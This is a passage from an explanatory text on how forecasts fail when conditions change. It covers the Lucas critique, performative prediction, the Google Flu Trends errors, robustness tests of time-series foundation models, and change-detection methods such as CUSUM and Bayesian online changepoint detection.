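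To compare policies, economists changed the policy variables x and kept the parameters θ at their estimated values. But θ summarises decisions by households and firms, who take into account what they expect the government to do. If λ is the rule the government follows, the parameters depend on it and should be written θ(λ), so a new rule changes them.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates treated any credit as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end will buy sooner to get it, so a temporary credit has a larger immediate effect than a permanent one. Using a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, after an average of five years without one, would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implied.

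His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected:

$$\text{output} = \text{trend} + k\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose k, the extra output per point of unexpected inflation, is 0.5 and firms expect 2% inflation. Output is then 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation, and an economist who fits a line to the past data finds a stable relationship. A government that relies on it might aim for 4% inflation every year, but the extra output disappears once firms expect 4%. More data from the old policy would make the estimate of k more precise but would not improve the advice.

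Lucas accepted that his argument only occasionally matters for short-term forecasting. Forecasters already adjusted their models using recent errors, much like the intercept correction above, and he took this as a sign that the parameters were drifting. He thought economists could predict the effects of a policy that follows a clear, publicly understood rule, but not those of a series of unannounced decisions.

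A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Clements and Hendry add that a model can forecast badly after a location shift even though its policy implications remain correct.

### When forecasts change their own outcomes

A forecast can also change behaviour directly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that forecasts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

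$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about would return the same model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Engineers usually respond to changed data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

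$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the smallest curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If a model forecasts a single number and uses squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

For example, a navigation app might forecast the driving time on a short cut. If it forecasts 30 minutes, the drive takes 30 minutes. A longer forecast deters drivers, which makes the drive faster, and a shorter forecast does the opposite. Each retraining sets the new forecast to the last observed driving time. The table starts from a forecast of 35 minutes and varies how much the driving time changes for each minute the forecast changes.

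| Response per minute | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 35 | 27.5 | 31.3 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| 1.2 minutes | 35 | 24 | 37.2 | 21.4 | 40.4 | 17.6 |

The forecast settles at 30 if the response is weaker, but each correction overshoots by more than the last if it is stronger. A forecast of 30 would still be stable in that case, but retraining from any other forecast moves further away from it.

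Retraining can also fail when a decision depends on whether the forecast is above a threshold. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that forecast which patients will soon be readmitted and give those at high risk extra care. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk, extra care halves it, and the hospital provides that care when the forecast is above 30%. The first model forecasts 40%, so the patients get the care and 20% are readmitted. The retrained model forecasts 20%, so the hospital stops the care and 40% are readmitted. The forecast keeps alternating between 40% and 20% with each retraining.

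The hospital could avoid this by forecasting the risk with and without extra care. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest the same approach for loans, with default forecasts that depend on the interest rate. They note that this doesn't solve the harder problem that applicants may change their finances to look safer to the model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. The same mathematics applies to a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. If the bank forecast a 50% default rate for everyone, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. For every ten points the bank raises or lowers a group's forecast from 50%, that group's actual default rate rises or falls by two points.

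| Model | Forecast for the riskier group | Real default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its forecasts are wrong. By exaggerating the difference between the groups, it pushes their outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. It also causes more borrowers in the riskier group to default. Performative risk counts only prediction error, so the model that minimizes it isn't necessarily the best one for the borrowers, or even for the bank.

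The stable model is easier to find than the optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that engineers can check whether a model is stable using only the data that results from its use, but to find the optimal model they need to know how people would respond to models that nobody has used. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models are close to each other when people respond weakly and the loss function meets certain mathematical conditions. Their experiment used real credit records but simulated the applicants' responses, so it can't show how strongly real applicants respond.

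### Outside change and self-caused change together

The original theory assumes that only the model changes the data, and that the same model always produces the same data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add an outside distribution P that can change over time:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

The share α of the data comes from outside causes and doesn't respond to the model. This loosens the condition for retraining, because only the remaining share can overshoot:

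$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\beta}$$

In the navigation example, retraining failed with the stronger response of 1.2. If the app doesn't affect a quarter of the recorded journeys, the overall response is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, and the forecast settles as long as those unaffected journeys stay the same.

When the outside part changes, the stable model moves, and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic prove an upper limit on the total extra loss, compared with using the stable model of each moment. The limit is proportional to the starting error plus the total distance the stable model moves. A single location shift therefore adds a fixed amount to the limit, while repeated large changes keep raising it. The limit also contains the factor 1/(1 − c), where c is the share of the error that can remain after one retraining. This factor is 2 if c is 0.5 and 10 if c is 0.9, so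 a system with strong feedback also recovers more slowly from outside shocks.

Either cause can produce any of the shifts in the first table. Fybish and Susnjak describe an ageing population as an outside change in a hospital's patients. A system that sorts patients by urgency might itself cause a covariate shift by changing who comes to the hospital. Extra care after a high-risk forecast changes the link between symptoms and readmission, which is a concept shift. The hospital may be unable to identify the cause from its records alone, and may need to vary how it uses the model to find out.

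### Errors that leave no trace

Unlike the hospital, people who use a forecast that helps to make itself true see no sign that it was wrong. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call this an error without an error signal.

In one thought experiment, two police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the forecasts essentially random, but nobody knows. One captain sends more officers to the forecast areas, and the other only changes which officers go there. Suppose every area has ten crimes a week, and police record three with normal patrols and six with extra ones. The first captain finds twice as much recorded crime in the forecast areas as elsewhere and concludes that the system works. The second finds no difference and starts looking for the fault.

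The captains are invented, but a well-known experiment from the 1960s had a similar design. Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils about to make great intellectual progress, although the researchers had picked the names at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. King and Mertens note that later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects.

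Self-fulfilling forecasts can be most harmful where mistakes are irreversible. If doctors withdraw life support because they forecast that a patient in a coma will not recover, the patient dies and the forecast counts as correct. A model trained on such records learns to predict death for similar patients, including any who would have recovered with continued life support.

Accuracy and calibration can't reveal the problem, because both compare forecasts with outcomes that the forecasts have influenced. A controlled trial can reveal it by comparing similar cases in which people did and didn't act on the forecast. In the police example, the department could leave patrols unchanged in a randomly chosen half of the forecast areas. Doctors can't withhold or withdraw life support at random, so the problem is hardest to correct in some of the most serious cases.

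### Recommenders trained on their own clicks

A recommender determines which items can produce data, because a feed records clicks only on the posts it showed. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same problem in lending, where a bank that uses a model to approve loans later has repayment records only for the applicants it approved.

Suppose a feed tests each new post on 20 people and then shows only the posts with the highest click rates. A post that 10% of people would click has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of getting no clicks in the test. If that happens, the feed drops the post, and its estimated click rate stays at zero. If the post instead gets an unusually high number of clicks, the feed keeps showing it, and further data soon bring its estimate down to the true 10%. The system therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, however many clicks it collects on the posts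 it shows.

This is a form of covariate shift, because the posts in the training data differ from the posts the system could have shown. Engineers can correct for it by dividing the weight of each click by the probability that the system showed the post. The correction fails if that probability is zero, so the system has to show some posts at random, including a few that people will probably ignore.

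Recommendations may also change what people like. Suppose a user would click 10% of football posts if the system forecast no interest, and each ten-point rise in the forecast makes the system show enough extra football to raise the real click rate by five points. Starting from 10%, repeated retraining moves the forecast to 15%, 17.5% and eventually 20%. The model is then stable and perfectly calibrated, but half of the 20% click rate it predicts results from the extra football it caused the system to show.

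The numbers are invented, and real effects could be much weaker. Measuring them requires an experiment, such as giving some users a feed whose topics don't depend on their clicks. Fybish and Susnjak cite work by Khritankov suggesting that feedback loops may become visible only after a system has been in use for some time, so a short trial could miss them.

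## What happened to forecasting systems when conditions changed

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. It is one of the best-documented cases of a forecasting system whose conditions changed, because official figures came out a week or two after each estimate and anyone could compare the two. Like the feeds that train on their own clicks, it used data that the company running it could alter.

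### Flu estimates from web searches

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, usually one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, set out to estimate the same share within about a day. They counted weekly searches for 50 million common queries and tested how well each query, on its own, matched the CDC figures in nine regions. They then added the best queries together until the estimates for held-out weeks stopped improving, which happened at 45 queries. The final model has one input:

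$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, and logit(P) is the logarithm of P/(1 − P). The model was fitted to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions.

On 42 later weeks held out from training, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's. But those weeks, like the training data, contained only ordinary seasonal flu. The training data also contained no summers, because the CDC provided no figures outside the flu season.

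Choosing from 50 million queries also makes coincidences likely. If an unrelated query has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the flu figures very well, about 50 unrelated queries will do so. Of the 55 queries that ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu. Some were about high school basketball, which is played at the same time of year. The chosen 45 all looked relevant, but some may have tracked winter more closely than flu.

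### The missed wave of 2009

Google Flu Trends' estimates were far too low when a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that the model picked up only 3% of the flu-like illness that doctors reported above the normal level for the season. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of the opposite error, that worried healthy people might inflate the estimates in a pandemic.

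*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the model's correlation with the CDC figures fell to 0.29 in this first wave, leaving out two weeks of intense news coverage. Olson and colleagues report a squared correlation of 0.91 for the same wave, probably because they treated those weeks differently. Correlation is a poor measure of accuracy here anyway, because estimates can rise and fall at the right times and still miss 97% of the extra illness.

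The main cause seems to have been a concept shift, in which the same amount of illness led to different searches. Queries about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis made up 48% of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of these searches than the CDC figures would have predicted. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to match the official data. Cook and colleagues also suggest that people use different words when they fall ill in summer. People with mild symptoms also seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, which would have changed the link between illness and the CDC figures.

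In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries. Searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the new model's search volume, up from 8% in the old one. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC figures for the first wave, but Google had trained it on that wave. In the autumn wave, which was a better test, it picked up 74% of the excess illness.

### Two years of high estimates

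The new model did well for about two years. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model's estimates were then above the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. The largest error came in January 2013, when the model estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness and the CDC reported 4.52%.

*Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives Google's explanation that heavy media coverage led healthy people to search for flu. Google already had a filter for sudden bursts of searches, which usually last three to seven days after a news story, but the filter didn't catch a rise that lasted all season. Copeland and colleagues also tried other models on the worst weeks, including the existing model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012 and an elastic net, which gives each query its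 own weight and penalises large weights.

| Week starting | CDC | Model in use | Same model, retrained | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

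Over these five weeks the average error was 4.6 percentage points for the model in use, 2.4 after retraining and 1.1 for the elastic net. Google had planned to update the model every year but kept the 2009 version because it was performing well. The elastic net's result probably overstates its accuracy, since Google was looking for a fix after it knew how the season had turned out.

Lazer and colleagues doubt that media coverage was the main cause. Bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 also attracted heavy coverage, without causing similar errors. The overestimates began before the coverage that Google blamed. In the first week of 2012 the model's estimate was about 65% too high, but few people noticed because there was little flu and the gap was only 1.1 percentage points.

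"The Parable of Google Flu" attributes much of Google Flu Trends' error to two causes. The first is Google's changes to its search engine. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. A person with a cold might then search for flu, and the model would count this as a sign of more flu. The second is that the engineers relied on search data alone and ignored both recent CDC reports and the time of year.

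Overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data, was a danger with so many queries and so few data points. It could help explain why the first model failed outside winter. It explains the later errors less well, because an overfitted model should do badly from its first new season, and the 2009 version did well at first. A change in how people searched fits the timing better. Outsiders couldn't test this directly because Google kept its list of queries secret. Google had reason to, since searches for one of the queries rose immediately when the New York Times printed it in 2008.

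### How recent reports repaired the estimates

In 2013 Google retrained the model and reduced the influence of news coverage. The estimates for the following season were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues then combined three kinds of information, the Flu Trends estimate g, the CDC's figure f from two weeks earlier, and the recent errors of Flu Trends:

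$$\hat f_t = \alpha + \beta_1 g_t + \beta_2 f_{t-2} + \beta_3 (g_{t-2}-f_{t-2}) + \beta_4 (g_{t-3}-f_{t-3}) + \text{season}$$

The error terms work like the intercept correction in the previous section, lowering the estimate if Flu Trends was recently too high.

| Model, 2013–14 season | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.211 |
| Older CDC figures and the time of year | 0.233 |
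| All of these, with recent errors | 0.085 |

Although Google Flu Trends drew on billions of searches, it was not significantly more accurate on its own than a projection from old CDC reports. Combining the two improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount across regions, but not in the national data, which covered only 30 weeks.

Google adopted the same remedy in 2014, when Stefansen's *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* announced a model that would use CDC figures throughout the season instead of only in training. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) describe ARGO, which combines search data with past flu levels and outperformed every earlier model based on Google searches, including the latest Flu Trends. By then Google had closed the public Flu Trends site and said in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would support research institutions instead.

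Flu Trends could be corrected because doctors kept reporting flu cases. Search data would be most useful in a country without such reports, but that country would have had no way to tell that the estimates had drifted.

### House prices and lockdowns

When a company acts on its forecasts, it can be hard to separate forecast errors from bad decisions. Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought houses, made light repairs and resold them within months. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business, telling shareholders that house prices had been much less predictable than it had expected. It also reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had bought many of them for more than it now expected to sell them for.

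Part of that loss was due to Zillow's policy on how much to offer for a given forecast and how many houses to buy. It bought more than twice as many houses in the third quarter of 2021 as in the second. A company in this kind of business can lose money even if its forecasts are unbiased. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and the company's estimates are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or too low. If the company offers whatever it estimates, owners who know their house's value will accept $420,000 and refuse $380,000, so the company overpays for every house it buys. Either a better forecast or lower offers would reduce the loss. The size of the write-down doesn't show how much forecast error and policy each contributed.

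The COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 changed many series at once. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) cites studies in which previously well-calibrated models of electricity demand made errors several times their usual size. The lockdowns caused a location shift, so how long the errors lasted would have depended on which past values a model used. Suppose that normal demand is 100 and a spring lockdown cuts it to 85. A model that copies yesterday's demand recovers after a day, as it did with the sandwich sales, but one that copies the same week of the previous year forecasts 15 too high throughout the lockdown. If demand is back to normal a year later, the second model forecasts 15 too low for just as long, because it is copying demand from the lockdown.

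### Traffic that is either fast or slow

A real system usually goes through a particular change only once, with several causes mixed together. Researchers can separate the causes better by testing multiple models on the same changes. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained time-series models, two versions of Amazon's Chronos and one of Salesforce's Moirai, on traffic data they had not been trained on. The models received 14 hours of speeds from road sensors in Los Angeles or the San Francisco Bay Area, all among the 50 most congested in their region, and forecast the next 15 to 60 minutes.

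Wang and colleagues classed a forecast period as free flow if actual speeds stayed above 55 mph, as congestion if they stayed below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise. For Bay Area forecasts one hour ahead, the models' average error was about 3 mph overall but about 11 mph in transitions. The overall error was much lower because free flow was so common.

The models' 90% intervals also had their worst coverage in transitions. The intervals from Chronos-Bolt, one of the Chronos models, contained only 54.9% of the true speeds in Bay Area transitions.

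For example, suppose traffic on a busy road is moving at 55 mph at 6:45 in the morning, with a 60% chance that it will soon speed up to about 65 mph and a 40% chance that it will jam and slow to about 15 mph. The mean is 45 mph, a speed the traffic will probably not hold for long. A model that predicts a single interval around the middle, such as 30 to 60 mph, misses both likely outcomes. The bun forecast had the same problem, since its mean was 20 and the shop never sold 20 buns. For a driver, the same journey may take 4 minutes or 16.

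Widening a prediction interval improves coverage only once the interval is wide enough to include one of the likely speeds. Wang and colleagues tried adaptive conformal inference, which widens intervals after recent misses. It raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage in Bay Area transitions only from 54.9% to 56.1%.

The pretrained model's forecast consists of 100 sampled speeds, and the proposed remedy replaces some of these with speeds that followed similar readings in the past. It uses each sensor's past data to calculate how often traffic at a given speed later became free-flowing or congested, and replaces more samples when a change of state is more likely. It replaces none when traffic is flowing freely with no sign of a jam. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the samples, so if 15 of the 100 are now near 15 mph, the lower end drops to about 15 mph and the interval includes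 both congested and free-flowing traffic.

| One-hour forecasts, transitions | Coverage before | After mixing in past outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area, Chronos-T5 | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Bay Area, Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 71.2% |
| Bay Area, Moirai | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Los Angeles, Chronos-T5 | 68.2% | 78.3% |
| Los Angeles, Chronos-Bolt | 68.6% | 78.7% |
| Los Angeles, Moirai | 80.3% | 84.1% |

However, the intervals also become about 50–80% wider. Wang and colleagues measured average error and coverage, and neither penalises a wide interval, so it isn't clear that the forecasts became better overall. A proper score such as the continuous ranked probability score would have shown whether they did.

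It is also unclear whether the pretrained models were needed. Drawing forecasts directly from each sensor's past outcomes, without a model, gave about 82% coverage in transitions in both regions. The overall error of this method in Los Angeles was 12.9 mph, against about 6 mph for the models, but in the Bay Area it was 3.11 mph, almost the same as the models' 3.04 to 3.09 mph.

Part of the low coverage in transitions arises because the researchers sorted periods by outcome, which is the selection that causes the forecaster's dilemma. If 20% of periods turn out to be transitions, a forecaster whose intervals contain half of the speeds in transitions and every speed at other times has exactly 90% coverage overall. So low coverage in transitions doesn't prove that intervals are too narrow on average. But the pretrained models' intervals were, because they had only about 90% coverage in free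 flow and less in congestion.

All the methods had similar errors during transitions, about 9 to 11 mph, because one sensor's past speeds rarely show whether a jam is coming, though data from sensors further along the road might. More history from the same sensor would mainly improve the estimate of how likely a jam is.

### Faults added to the input

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets of energy use, weather and the condition of electrical equipment. The models ranged from simple statistical rules to three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. Each model forecast the next 96 values from the previous 336, once with clean data and once with a fault added. The researchers used four kinds of fault, each at five levels of severity, and placed them where they would do the most damage, for instance near a turning point or in a stretch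 on which forecasts depended heavily.

| Fault in the input | Typical rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| A short shock, shifted or stretched in time | 4% |
| Several series react to one event with the wrong timing or direction | 0.1% |
| The trend, seasonal pattern and volatility change, and blocks of data go missing | about 18,000% |
| A faulty sensor's error spreads to other series, which then lose data | about 1,400% |

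The three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the highest average errors on faulted data, between 153 and 166. Two older recurrent networks, GRU and LSTM, had the lowest, at about 0.8. On clean data, TimesFM ranked second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th, although Zhao and colleagues describe the pretrained models as the most accurate there. They also call these models the most fragile, but this depends on the measure. By the median percentage rise in error, which limits the influence of a few extreme cases, the pretrained models ranked 10th, 17th and 18th of 21 in robustness.

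In the benchmark, models' accuracy on clean data was almost unrelated to their average error on faulted data, with a correlation of about 0.05. N-BEATS, the most accurate model on clean data, had the fourth-lowest error on faulted data. The benchmark's main reported result is that models with better clean accuracy were less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.54, but it measures robustness by the percentage rise in error, which favours models that were inaccurate to begin with. If two models both end up with an error of 100, the rise is about twice as large for the one that started at 0.5 as for the one that started at 1.

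The faults are also artificial, and this matters more than how the researchers measured robustness. They change only the model's input and leave the future it has to forecast as it was in the clean data. Suppose the input shows the shop's sandwich sales falling from 100 a day to 60. In this test, the correct forecast for the next day would still be about 100, so a model that forecast 60 would have a squared error of about 1,600, and one that forecast 100 would have almost none. If sales had really fallen because the office workers had gone, the errors would be reversed.

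This is a fair test of a broken sensor or a corrupted record, but it rewards the wrong behaviour for a real regime change. The forecast "same as last time" recovers fastest from a location shift, yet its average error in this test rose from 1.2 to about 130.

The GRU and LSTM may have succeeded for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these networks smooth out the faults. A standard version of either network also can't forecast values above a fixed maximum. This limit helps when extreme values in the input are false, but it made the LSTM flood model described earlier underestimate the runoff from extreme storms.

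### Newer models on artificial series

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested two more recent models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. They generated 200-step series from simple formulas, changed one setting at a time and checked whether the forecast for the next 200 steps kept the pattern. In one test, the series rose by 1 at each step for a fixed number of steps, then fell by 1 at each step for the same number, and repeated this cycle. Chronos-2's forecasts began to depart from this pattern when each rise or fall lasted 50 steps, and TimesFM-2.5's when it lasted 25.

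Longer phases leave fewer reversals to learn from, and with phases of 50 steps the models saw only three. However, both models correctly continued a smooth wave that repeated every 100 steps after seeing only two cycles. The zigzag with 50-step phases also repeats every 100 steps, so the number of repetitions can't be the whole explanation. Jander and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many smooth cycles and few sudden reversals. If so, training on more series with reversals might help.

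They also conclude that both models overestimate persistence, meaning how strongly one value resembles the last. Some of the evidence for this is weak. In one test, each value was a fraction β of the previous one plus random noise, and the models' forecasts were nearly flat lines. A flat line is close to the best forecast for such a series. With β = 0.6, the best forecast five steps ahead is only 8% of the current value, and it is soon practically zero. Because the best forecast is an average over possible outcomes, it is smoother than the series itself, so this test can't distinguish a biased model from an ideal one.

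### The case for scenario-based tests

Zhao, Xu and Xue, who also worked on TS-Fault, argue that benchmarks should be built around such scenarios. Most current benchmarks report a model's average error on held-out data, or its error after researchers randomly add noise or delete values. Real failures have more structure. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, heating demand in Texas reached a record, power plants froze, sensors failed together, and millions of people lost electricity for days. Adding independent random noise to each series can't reproduce such a chain of events.

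Zhao and colleagues divide failures into four families, according to whether the change is brief or lasting and whether it affects one series or the links between several. They are the same four as in TS-Fault:

- **A local shock** affects one series briefly, as when a sensor sticks or demand jumps for a day.
- **A broken dependency** briefly changes how series move together. Each looks normal by itself, but two share prices that usually rise together may move in opposite directions.
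- **A regime change with missing data** alters one series for good, and the records fail just when the change happens.
- **A cascade** starts in one place and spreads, as when a failed power line overloads its neighbours.

They want benchmark developers to publish the type, settings and severity of the failure in each test case, and to report results for each case separately. An engineer could then see, for example, that a model copes with a two-hour sensor failure but not a two-day one, which an average error can't show. They also want researchers to vary the change in conditions and the loss of data separately. The two occur together in TS-Fault's third kind of fault, so its results can't show which one made the forecasts worse.

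Adding newly generated faults also helps when testing pretrained models, whose training data may include the public datasets that benchmarks use. The models can't have seen the faulted versions, so the faulted half of the test is better protected from memorisation than the clean half. The protection is incomplete in TS-Fault because the future values are still the original ones, so a model that had memorised them could ignore the fault and score well.

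One objection is that larger models will eventually learn from enough storms and pandemics to make such tests unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues reply that the next failure may not resemble any in the record. The evidence on weather partly supports both positions. Learned models could forecast strong cyclones in one ocean after training on strong cyclones in another, but not after training only on weak ones.

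History contains too few disasters of each kind for a thorough test, so it is reasonable to add invented failures and to count them as realistic if they have the right structure, though critics may find them less realistic than historical ones. TS-Fault's regime changes don't have the right structure, because they vanish when the forecast begins. The proposal allows scenarios that alter the future as well as the input. If half of the changes in a benchmark lasted and half were faults, a model couldn't do well by always following changes or always ignoring them. When the input doesn't show which kind of change has occurred, the best forecast would give both outcomes a substantial probability, and a proper scoring rule would reward that forecast.

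## Detecting a change and adapting to it

When sandwich sales drop sharply, the shop has to decide whether it had a bad day or conditions have changed. If it revises its forecast after every bad day, the forecast will change in response to chance. If it waits until it is certain, it may throw away unsold sandwiches for weeks. Statisticians have several ways of making this trade-off, but each requires someone to choose settings before knowing how often conditions will change.

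### Adding up deviations

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be put down to chance. Suppose the shop sells 100 sandwiches on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the days are independent. To watch for a drop, it updates a running total C after each day's sales y:

$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + (100 - y_t) - 5\big)$$

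The total rises on days when sales are more than 5 below average, falls on other days and never goes below zero. The shop raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends subtracting half the size of the shift one wants to detect, so subtracting 5 suits a drop of 10. In the ten days shown below, average sales are 10 lower from day 6 onward.

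| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 104 | 93 | 88 | 106 | 97 | 91 | 84 | 95 | 82 | 89 |
| Total C | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 15 | 28 | 34 |

The next table shows when the alarm would sound at four thresholds. Its last two columns give approximate long-run averages for normally distributed sales.

| Threshold h | Alarm in these ten days | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a drop of 10 |
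|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Day 3 (false) | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | Day 7 | 15 | 3 |
| 25 | Day 9 | 69 | 5 |
| 40 | None yet | 340 | 8 |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer much faster than it adds delay. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review the theory behind this. If false alarms come once every γ observations on average, and γ is large, the average delay of any method is at least about

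$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where D is the average evidence for the change in each new observation. (Formally, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old.) CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition, which is that the detector has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it stops, at a rate of D per observation.

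For a normal distribution whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 5 days to the time it takes to detect a one-standard-deviation drop, and about 18 days for a drop half that size. Small changes take a long time to detect with any method. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later, which is faster than usual, since the average delay at the threshold used is more than 200. Halving the threshold gives a false alarm at observation 112.

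CUSUM requires a known normal level, and the basic version assumes independent observations. If a slow day usually follows another slow day, the total will build up even when nothing has changed. To avoid this, engineers can add up forecast errors instead of sales. In the earlier example of the office that closed, the model's forecasts were 8 too high every day, and a running total of the errors would soon show it. But an alarm doesn't provide a new forecast, and when it sounds there may be only a few days of data from the new conditions.

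### A probability for each possible date

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, combine detection and forecasting. Their algorithm keeps a probability for each possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change. After each day's sales it does the following:

1. For each run length, calculate how probable today's sales were according to a forecast that uses only the days in that run.
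2. Multiply the run's probability by this figure, so that runs that forecast badly lose weight.
3. Move a fixed share of the probability to a run length of zero, and lengthen every other run by a day. If changes happen once every 250 days on average, the share is 1/250.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

The forecast is an average over the runs, weighted by their probabilities:

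$$P(y_{t+1} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_r P(y_{t+1} \mid \text{data in run } r)\, P(r \mid \text{data})$$

Suppose the shop's daily sandwich sales have long averaged about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The shop expects this average to change once in 250 days and thinks the new average would be around 100, with a standard deviation of 30. One day it sells 60 sandwiches.

| Latest sales | Chance that the old level still holds | Forecast for the next day |
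|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37% | 77 |
| 60, then 62 | Less than 0.1% | 63 |
| 60, then 103 | 97% | 100 |

After the first bad day, the forecast is 77 sandwiches, although the shop expects to sell either about 100 or about 64. As with the buns, the shop needs the full probability forecast, which has two peaks here, to decide how many to make.

The 37% depends on ordinary days following a normal distribution. If they followed the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier for share prices (a tail exponent of 3), one such day would leave about a 90% chance that nothing had changed. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the algorithm to data with outliers.

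Adams and MacKay tried the method on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, looking for changes in volatility. They marked the start of the OPEC oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation on their chart. They also tried it on measurements from drilling a well, where the drops in run length closely matched the abrupt changes in the data. The forecast's stated uncertainty also rose just after each change, as it should when few observations are relevant.

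The algorithm assumes that each new level is independent of the old one. If the office reopens and sales return to 100, the algorithm has to relearn that level from scratch. It also assumes that conditions are constant between changes, so it suits sudden breaks better than slow drift.

### Windows and forgetting

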